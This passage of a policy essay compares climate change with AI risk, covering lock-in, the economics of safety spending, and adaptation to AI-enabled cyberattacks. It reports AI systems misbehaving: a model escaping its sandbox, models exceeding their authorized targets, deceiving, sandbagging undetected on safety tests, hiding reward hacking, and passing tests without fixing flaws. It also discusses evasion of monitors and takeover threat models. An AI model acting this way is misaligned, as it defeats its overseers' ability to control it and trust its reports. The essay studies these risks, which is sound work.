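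The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change, and that software doesn't die but still decays. He also thinks it unlikely that one power will take over the world. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

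Hanson's examples are weaker than they look, because no firm or nation can reload an exact copy of its founders. A more serious problem for the lock-in argument is that the original system would have to judge situations its makers never imagined, and its goals might not determine what it should do. The argument also depends on developers being able to make an AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal, which people who fear loss of control doubt. Lock-in by a government and loss of control are both possible, but lock-in becomes more practical as developers get better at preventing loss of control.

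Climate policy has nothing like this. A government can commit its successors to a warmer planet, but it can't make them keep burning coal.

### How bad the worst outcomes could be

Most economists expect warming to make people poorer than they would otherwise be, not to wipe them out. In a survey that Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan reported in 2021, 738 economists who had published on climate change expected damage of about 5% of world output by 2075 if warming continued at its current pace. Other estimates are much higher, such as Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig's 2024 calculation that each degree of warming lowers output by 12%. Even at that rate, two more degrees would leave the average person about 50% richer than today if income per person would otherwise have doubled. But people in the poorest and hottest countries would suffer enormously.

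Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers have neglected the worst cases of climate change, including extinction. Most economic models leave out wars, mass migration and simultaneous failures of several systems, so they can't show that these are unlikely and shouldn't be relied on for reassurance. But these omissions aren't much evidence for extinction. People already live in places from the Arctic to the Sahara, and warming would have to make all of these places uninhabitable or set off something else that killed the survivors. Kemp and colleagues call for research and do not predict extinction.

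People who expect AI to cause extinction have a more direct mechanism in mind, in which a system with unintended goals takes the resources people need. Such a system could also pursue survivors into their refuges, which heat and floods can't do.

Sceptics doubt that AI systems will be so single-minded. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes systems that make a desired result more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or modifying themselves to pursue it more consistently. Others doubt that killing everyone is feasible. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. One climate route they considered was manufacturing greenhouse gases far more potent than CO2. They found extinction very hard to bring about but could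 not rule it out. An AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control machinery in the physical world, keep running without human maintenance and avoid detection.

The RAND study is a good reason to think human extinction would be difficult even for a hostile AI to cause. But a takeover could be permanent without killing everyone, if people never regained the power to reverse it. So even without extinction, the worst outcomes claimed for AI are worse than those most experts expect from warming.

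### Early action and the last reversible step

Each year of emissions adds warming, most of which will last for centuries unless somebody pays to remove the CO2, so delay in cutting emissions always does some lasting harm. A year's delay in addressing AI risk might do no lasting harm, or a developer might publish a dangerous model or lose control of one during that year.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has extra value when people expect to learn something before they have to decide. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, with a 10% chance that the model proves dangerous and causes losses of 500. Publishing now has an expected value of 100 − 50 = 50. If the developer instead kept the model on its own servers for a year, found out whether it was dangerous, and published only if it was safe, it would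 give up one year's benefit, but the expected value would be 0.9 × 90 = 81. If the developer learned nothing during the year and then published, the expected value would be 90 − 50 = 40.

Early action on AI is therefore most valuable just before an irreversible step, and only if the extra time produces information or better safeguards. Securing a model's weights before a theft matters far more than doing so afterwards. The case for restricting a model is weaker if its developer can still withdraw it, would notice a problem in time, and would be willing to act.

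*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and proposes stopping before anyone builds artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. This makes sense if loss of control could happen during training or testing, because the last reversible step would then come before release. It also makes sense if nobody can tell which step is the last reversible one. If each year carried a 5% chance of passing that point unnoticed, each year of delay in stopping would add an expected loss of 5% of whatever people stood to lose, much as each year of emissions adds to the harm from warming.

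A developer can postpone publishing a model, and a government can require it to. But no single decision makes a country economically dependent on AI, so a government that waits for an obvious last chance to act may never see one.

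## Whether research can remove the hazard

Postponing a dangerous step is worth more if researchers use the time to make it safer. Climate scientists can estimate how much the planet warms in response to CO2, known as climate sensitivity, but they can't change it. Engineers can cut emissions by making clean energy cheap. The chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe depends partly on how its developers build it, so research might lower the hazard itself.

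### Diminishing returns

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p*<sub>0</sub> without any safety research, and research can never bring it below *q*, perhaps because some developer will ignore the results. Every *H* dollars of research halves the part above *q*. After *R* dollars, the chance is

*p* = *q* + (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *q*) × 2<sup>−*R*/*H*</sup>

For example, let *p*<sub>0</sub> be 1%, *q* 0.5% and *H* $100 billion. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, and reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion.

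| Total spending | Chance of catastrophe | Value of what the last $100 billion achieved |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.75% | $8.5 trillion |
| $200 billion | 0.625% | $4.3 trillion |
| $300 billion | 0.563% | $2.1 trillion |
| $700 billion | 0.504% | $133 billion |
| $800 billion | 0.502% | $66 billion |

The eighth $100 billion costs more than it is worth, although half the original risk remains.

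The answer depends heavily on *H*, which nobody has measured. The first dollar of research lowers the chance by 0.69 × 0.5%/*H*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If *H* is above about $12 trillion, that reduction is worth less than a dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero.

### How much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of function to the whole economy. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Research can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of the total risk. Jones counts only the lives of people alive today. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones compares this with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the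 Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Research can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Optimal spending on research is lower both when research is ineffective and when it is so effective that less of it is enough. Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk ranging from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33.1% of the draws, typically because the risk was low and research was ineffective.

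These percentages look too high, apparently because of a units error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. In the introduction, Jones values removing the entire 1% risk at only $100,000 per person. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years of research but only one year of the consumption given up to fund it. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, each spending figure applies to a risk ten times as high. The 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk would then be right for a 5% risk, and the best spending at the 1% baseline would be zero.

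That zero is no reason to stop funding safety research. It comes from assuming that halving the risk would cost a year's GDP, about $29 trillion, which is above the $12 trillion limit. On that assumption, $29 billion of research would lower a 1% risk by only 0.0003 percentage points. The assumption seems far too pessimistic for such a small field, where researchers can still start with the most promising problems. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Raising spending from millions to billions of dollars is easy to defend, but raising it to trillions would require evidence about *H* that doesn't exist yet.

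*The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into four probabilities: that AI able to do all human work arrives (*p*<sub>1</sub>), that it takes over the important decisions (*p*<sub>2</sub>), that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*<sub>3</sub>), and that its goals, if right at first, are impossible to correct later (*p*<sub>4</sub>). The chance of doom is *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × (*p*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>) × *p*<sub>4</sub>). If all four are 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. Alignment research can lower the last two, and reducing both to 10% would bring the total down to about 5%.

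With a discount rate of 3%, risk aversion of 1.5 and growth that rises to 30% a year, the paper's planner builds the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is 45% if risk aversion is 1, and about 0.001% if it is 2. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction, because each halving of consumption does equal harm and a 10% risk is as bad as three halvings. If growth rises to only 5%, the planner would still give up 71%.

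The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on alignment research. But the 87.5% is the share of income worth giving up for a perfect remedy, and the paper doesn't model whether research can produce one. Someone could accept that figure and still reasonably oppose expensive research that wouldn't work.

### What researchers have achieved

Developers can already reduce some kinds of AI misbehaviour substantially. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the o3 model to reason about written rules against deception. In their tests, it secretly broke rules in 0.4% of cases after the training, down from 13%. They also found that the trained model more often mentioned being tested, and that this awareness made it less likely to break rules, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

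In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when given a very difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. Astra's true rate could still be above zero (as high as 3% if there were 100 attempts, for example), but the drop from 48% is far too large to be chance.

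Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from its internal activity instead of its answers. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in automated scoring and to hide that aim. Four teams investigated it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. This is encouraging, though an aim that arose by accident might be harder to recognize. The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for picking out concepts inside a model, after a much simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests.

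Some measures have worsened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) finds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its visible reasoning, and that when told to underperform on tests, it can do so undetected. Transformer reports that OpenAI admitted it would probably be unable to catch Astra doing this covertly. These findings make it harder to interpret the simulation in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor caught 90% of one model's violations and 45% of the next one's, the flags would halve with no improvement in behaviour. The test of authorized targets is better evidence because it measures what a model did rather than what it wrote about its plans.

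Better behaviour also doesn't guarantee less danger. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If serious misbehaviour becomes half as common but each case does three times as much damage, the expected damage rises by 50%. To reduce the danger, research has to lower the rate of misbehaviour faster than growing capability raises the damage per case.

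### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked for without checking with them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour.

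Both sides of the debate can cite this case. Testing revealed a fault before the public had the model, and the company cancelled a release because of it. But the earlier improvement in Astra's behaviour did not carry over to the next version. The fault also seems closely related to something customers want, since a model that keeps trying when a task is hard may also keep trying when it should stop and ask.

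OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. How it dealt with the earlier model's fault matters more for tractability than its decision to hold that model back. Training that removes the cause of deception could help with later models, but training against one particular test might only teach a model to pass it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be making such decisions. That is a fair complaint, since a company with less money or more impatient investors could have released the model despite the same evidence.

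### Whether the methods will keep working

Pessimists think alignment may not be solved in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives several reasons besides the problem of imperfectly specified goals. A highly intelligent system doesn't necessarily have good goals, and training might produce the wrong goal even if developers stated the right one perfectly. Developers would also have to get alignment right the first time, while racing one another, because they couldn't try again once a system was able to take control.

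Others expect ordinary engineering to be enough. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that AI is easier to control than people, because developers can read and change every number inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on perfecting the model than on auditing it, monitoring it and restricting what it can access, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

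The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures will stay visible. Suppose developers release 14 generations of models in three years, and existing safety methods have a 90% chance of still working on each one. The chance that they work every time is only 23%. If developers catch nine out of ten failures before they cause harm, the chance of getting through all 14 generations without harm rises to 87%. GPT-6.1 Astra was the kind of failure developers can catch, and it fits the engineering view well. But success with visible failures is little evidence of how often developers will face hidden ones, such as a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test.

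### Safer systems and faster deployment

Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Training on human feedback began partly as alignment research. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique helped make ChatGPT possible, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into AI development.

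Companies also entrust more to a system they believe is safe. OpenAI promotes Astra's alignment to customers as a reason to delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". If research halves the danger of each task and customers delegate four times as many, the total danger doubles. The customers may still be better off because they get four times the benefit, but the danger also falls on outsiders, who may not benefit.

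This doesn't make safety research self-defeating. A method for detecting deception in a model gives a developer less commercial advantage than a method for making the model follow instructions, so a funder worried about speeding up the race can favour research on detection. And if safe methods are easy to adopt, a developer loses less by using them and has less incentive to cut corners. The danger is greatest when a method improves a system's apparent safety more than its actual safety.

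### Letting AI do the research

AI systems may eventually do most of the safety research. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes this as the industry's main strategy, in which each generation of models helps to align a slightly more capable successor. This approach could lower *H* a great deal, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model that does good research, far more than the number of good researchers it could hire. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed experts in TasteVal, which suggests that choosing experiments will not be the obstacle.

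In an early test in July 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model with a deliberately planted aim. A single investigation found the aim 13% of the time, and combining the results of many raised this to 42%. Models have improved greatly since then, but the test's designers could score the agent's work because they knew what it was supposed to find. Real safety researchers can't do this because they don't know the right answer in advance.

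When safety research has no answer key, people have to check the results. If checking takes up a fifth of a project and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only five times as fast. A computer can often score capability work, so AI could speed that work up more, at least until computing power runs short. Automation could therefore speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capability research.

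The AI doing the research might also be unreliable in the way the research is meant to detect. According to Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra deliberately does badly on some safety-related tasks, though this is one researcher's suspicion rather than a measurement. Developers could reduce the problem by having different models check one another and by starting with work that people can verify, but both become harder as the research gets beyond what people understand.

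### The precedent of cheap solar power

For climate change, the best example of successful research is the work that made clean energy cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. BloombergNEF, a research company, found that battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025. These advances made it cheaper to avoid emitting CO2, but didn't change how much each emitted tonne warms the planet.

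Much of the fall in the price of solar panels came from manufacturing rather than laboratory research. The price has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total ever produced, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Governments could therefore make panels cheaper by buying more of them, and the purchases did little harm. AI developers also learn by releasing products, but if a system is dangerous, each release adds to the risk. Subsidizing the use of AI would not make it safer in the way that subsidizing solar power made clean energy cheaper.

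Progress on solar power is also easier to verify than progress on alignment, because a buyer can read a panel's output from a meter. A panel keeps working when somebody builds a more powerful one, whereas an alignment method has to keep up with the systems it applies to. But avoiding each tonne of CO2 requires equipment, while a discovery that makes AI systems safe could spread as software at very little cost. If alignment research succeeds, it could reduce the hazard faster than solar power has reduced emissions.

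### What a delay can buy

The insurance argument for AI is stronger if the money makes a catastrophe less likely, as rewiring a house makes a fire less likely. House insurance doesn't prevent fires, and nobody could collect on a policy against human extinction. Nordhaus's condition is that spending must lower the chance of ruin. Researchers can partly test whether their work meets this condition by measuring whether their methods keep working from one model to the next.

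Whether research can remove the hazard also affects the value of waiting. Suppose a new kind of system carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and research can't lower the risk below 1% but halves the part above 1% every two years. Waiting two years lowers the risk to 3%, and waiting four lowers it to 2%. If nobody does the research, the risk is still 5% after four years, and people have gone without the system's benefits with no gain in safety. The first two years of research lower the risk by twice as much as the next two, so the case for continuing a pause weakens over time unless researchers find better methods.

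OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 give some idea of what a short delay can achieve. After the sandbox escape, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and Heath reports that it shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the work as securing its research environments, monitoring models' reasoning more widely and advancing alignment research. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days later, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

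A company can isolate its test machines in days, but it can't expect to solve an open research problem that quickly. Short pauses are therefore mainly useful for improving security and testing. A pause meant to give researchers time to solve alignment would probably have to last years. A government that imposed one would need to fund the research and give outside researchers access to the most capable models, since some faults may appear only in those.

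## Preventing the hazard and adapting to it

If research doesn't make AI systems safe in time, people can still try to make the rest of society harder to damage. Climate policymakers call this adaptation. Mitigation means reducing the hazard itself, for example by replacing a coal plant with wind turbines. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. By 2007 the country had adapted by building shelters and a warning system, and a storm of similar strength that year killed about 3,400.

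### Who pays and who benefits

Most adaptation helps whoever pays for it, so countries have less reason to leave it to others than they do with emissions cuts. In the earlier example of 100 countries, cutting a unit of emissions cost a country 10 and brought it only 1 in benefits. If a sea wall also costs 10 but prevents 15 of damage at home, the country gains by building it whatever the others do. The wall also protects residents who would rather not contribute, but the government can tax them without a treaty.

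That works only for countries that can afford the wall. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2024 they received $28.2–31.7 billion in public money from abroad, about a tenth of that. Governments have called for this funding to triple by 2035, but after inflation that would still cover only 20–29% of the need. The $305 billion also excludes what private companies will have to spend to protect themselves, which could double the figure.

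Private investors contribute little to public adaptation. UNEP's *Slow climate adaptation is threatening lives and economies* (2025) estimates that they contribute about $5 billion a year and could contribute $50 billion. Unlike a solar farm, a flood barrier usually produces nothing that investors can sell. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the gap in finance for climate adaptation* shows that foreign governments also favour mitigation, although the Paris Agreement aims for a balance. A donor's own citizens benefit from a solar farm in Kenya, but hardly at all from a flood barrier there.

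Money can't solve every adaptation problem. In its 2022 report, the IPCC distinguished soft limits, where a remedy may exist but people can't currently use it, from hard limits, where no remedy would work. A farmer who can't afford irrigation faces a soft limit, which a loan could remove. Some coral reefs have already reached a hard limit, because nobody can protect a whole reef from hot water. Only mitigation can keep a system from reaching a hard limit.

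### A phishing attack, step by step

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply the same division to AI in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Mitigation changes what AI systems can do or who can use them, while adaptation leaves both unchanged and reduces the resulting harm. They note that adaptation receives about 27% of climate finance, by an OECD estimate, whereas work on the most advanced AI concentrates on the systems themselves.

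Preventing the hazard by supervising AI developers will probably get harder as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and within two years a company offered to train a model of similar quality for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more compute than GPT-3. A regulator trying to supervise everyone who could build a system of a given ability would eventually have to supervise private individuals.

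Adaptation can work at three points, called avoidance, defence and remedy. In one example, a criminal uses AI to spear phish an arms manufacturer by sending deceptive emails tailored to particular people.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal has a model write convincing emails to the company's staff | Avoidance: the company hides staff names and addresses, and the threat of prison deters some criminals |
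| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email, and the criminal gets into the company's files | Defence: staff training, warnings about suspicious emails, and a second person's approval for sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: false documents among the real ones, and measures to stop staff with unwritten knowledge from going to work for that state |

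None of these measures changes the AI model. Suppose such attacks would otherwise cost the company $10 million a year, and each of the three kinds of measure halves the loss. Together they reduce it to $1.25 million, though the saving would be smaller if one weakness undermined all three.

The company pays for most of this and gets most of the benefit, as with a sea wall. But some adaptation to AI is like cutting emissions, in that most of the benefit goes to others. Many companies build their products on the same free, open-source software, so a volunteer who fixes a flaw in it protects all of them and usually earns nothing.

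### Adaptation buffers

Coastal engineers have decades to prepare for rising seas. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes a much shorter period for AI, called the adaptation buffer, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when the first AI system gains a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widespread. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

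The buffer ends because matching a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on a particular AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

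Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability and by forecasting the ability earlier. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to overhaul their computer security. If downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimates, hospitals need about eight months' warning before the first model has the ability. Delaying the spread by a few months would reduce the warning they need by the same amount.

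Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. A new technique could also greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded, in which case there would be no buffer.

### Resilience or restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is selling a product or stealing passwords, so it can't refuse thieves without also refusing honest marketers. An email filter or a web browser can look for signs of the attack itself and stop it, whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

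They also think that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. Many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws, and the protection could disappear if someone stole a model. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous.

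Narayanan and Kapoor say that publishing the weights of powerful models would help defenders if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend publishing cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed course could affect only later models. This is the weakest part of their case, because they would permanently give up an option based on the disputed view that AI is an ordinary technology.

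The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) concedes that attackers, unlike hospitals and schools, don't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt new tools. It attributes governments' neglect of resilience partly to the number of people who would have to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, but protecting a country's hospitals, power grids and small businesses requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

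Preventing climate change requires cooperation among more actors than adapting to it does, and for AI the reverse is true. Nearly every large country must act to cut emissions, while a single city can build a flood barrier. A few governments could restrict the leading AI developers, but adapting to what those developers build requires work by millions of organisations.

### Software security in 2026

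Narayanan and Kapoor expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix what they find before anyone attacks. AI has made the searching faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. It also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

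The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the number of flaws has doubled. The number exploited has therefore doubled too, from fewer than 700 last year to about 1,400 this year.

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The project lets selected companies and open-source developers use Anthropic's Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws itself to the people who maintain open-source projects, and keeps a public ledger of the results. The table compares two counts of that ledger. The earlier count is from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The later one combines VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) with figures from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet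 Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months, the number of reports without a recorded fix grew by 2,770, while the number of fixes grew by 15. At that rate of fixing, clearing the existing reports would take more than 50 years. If downloadable models are four months behind, the buffer that began in April had ended by the time the ledger showed 202 fixes.

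The ledger understates how quickly defenders fix flaws. It omits the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). It may also be out of date, since Anthropic did not update it from May until early September. The 217 open-source fixes it lists are therefore a minimum, but even if the true number were several times higher, most of the reported flaws would still be open.

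Much of the delay comes from checking. By early October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic called this human work the bottleneck. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even when a report is correct, somebody still has to write a fix and users have to install it. The experts Todd consulted for *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* see fixing as the real bottleneck.

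AI can also write fixes for software flaws, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate, and some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

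The best news for defenders came in October, when Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, so nobody has to find and fix them one by one. But it covers only properties that somebody has stated precisely, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

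So far, AI has sped up the search for software flaws much more than their repair. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find, confirm and fix it, then get the fix to every user. Proofs that software is correct could change this because a computer can check them, but hospitals with old equipment and nobody to update it will benefit last.

### Where adaptation to AI stops

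A shortage of people to fix software is a soft limit, since money and better tools would help. Extinction is a hard limit because nobody would be left to adapt. Full loss of control is also a hard limit. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a future in which AI makes most important decisions, and suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, but that works only while the agencies can still enforce their orders.

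Narayanan and Kapoor think that measures against criminals, such as protecting power grids from hackers, would also protect people from an AI system with unintended goals. They are right as long as the system is too weak to get past the defences. Toner is much less optimistic about adapting to such systems, because people have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Stronger defences could still make loss of control less likely, even if they were useless once control was lost.

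Defences that rely on AI can also inherit its faults. An AI can write a repair that passes the tests without removing the flaw, much as models exploit mistakes in scoring, and an AI auditor may have the same blind spot as the system it audits. Machine-checked proofs largely avoid this problem because a small, separate program checks each step. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, although people still have to make sure it proves the right thing.

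### Whether adaptation weakens the will to prevent

Some environmentalists used to avoid talking about adaptation because they feared it would give governments an excuse to keep burning coal. In 1992, Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness, though he later changed his mind.

Experiments give little support to the fear that adaptation weakens support for cutting emissions. Amanda Carrico and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans who read about adaptation did not become less supportive of cutting emissions. Jan Urban and colleagues reached a similar result in four countries in 2021. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues did find in 2017 that reading about removing CO2 from the air, which is a different kind of measure, made climate change seem less threatening and so slightly lowered support for cutting emissions. All these experiments measured opinions after people read a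 short text, which is weak evidence about how a government behaves after spending billions on sea walls.

Adaptation can also give a country a good reason to spend less on mitigation. Suppose another degree of warming would cost a country 100 without sea walls and 60 with them. Spending 80 to prevent the warming is worthwhile before the country builds the walls but not afterwards. The country is right to spend less on prevention if it considers only itself, but its neighbours without walls would still lose 100.

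The same could happen with AI. A large bank that has secured its own systems has less reason to support limits on AI models, even if the local hospital is still exposed. The bank's defences also would not protect it after a loss of control, so good computer security is no reason to worry less about that risk. Conversely, a government that trusts its limits on AI models may neglect the defences of hospitals and power grids, which leaves them unprotected when the limits fail.

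### What has to be prevented

People can adapt to most fraud, phishing and cyberattacks. The damage can be severe, but victims can usually recover, and defenders can learn from each attack what to fix. The case for a treaty is weaker for these harms than for climate change, because a country can do much to protect itself.

An engineered pandemic calls for both prevention and adaptation. Laboratories that make DNA can screen their orders, and governments can stockpile masks and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. These measures would also help against natural diseases, so they are worth funding even if AI adds little to the danger. But many people could die before a vaccine arrived, so it also makes sense to delay the spread of any model that could help to start a pandemic. Growing dependence on AI also calls for both, because a company can adapt by keeping trained staff and manual procedures,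 but only if it acts before losing them.

Extinction and permanent loss of control have to be prevented, so for these outcomes the insurance argument supports only spending that makes them less likely.

The argument for pricing is somewhat stronger for harms that people can adapt to. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but someone still has to pay for it. At present, volunteers do some of the work, sorting through thousands of reports. A charge on developers could pay for that work, and a government could base the charge on the cost of the repairs without measuring how dangerous each model is.
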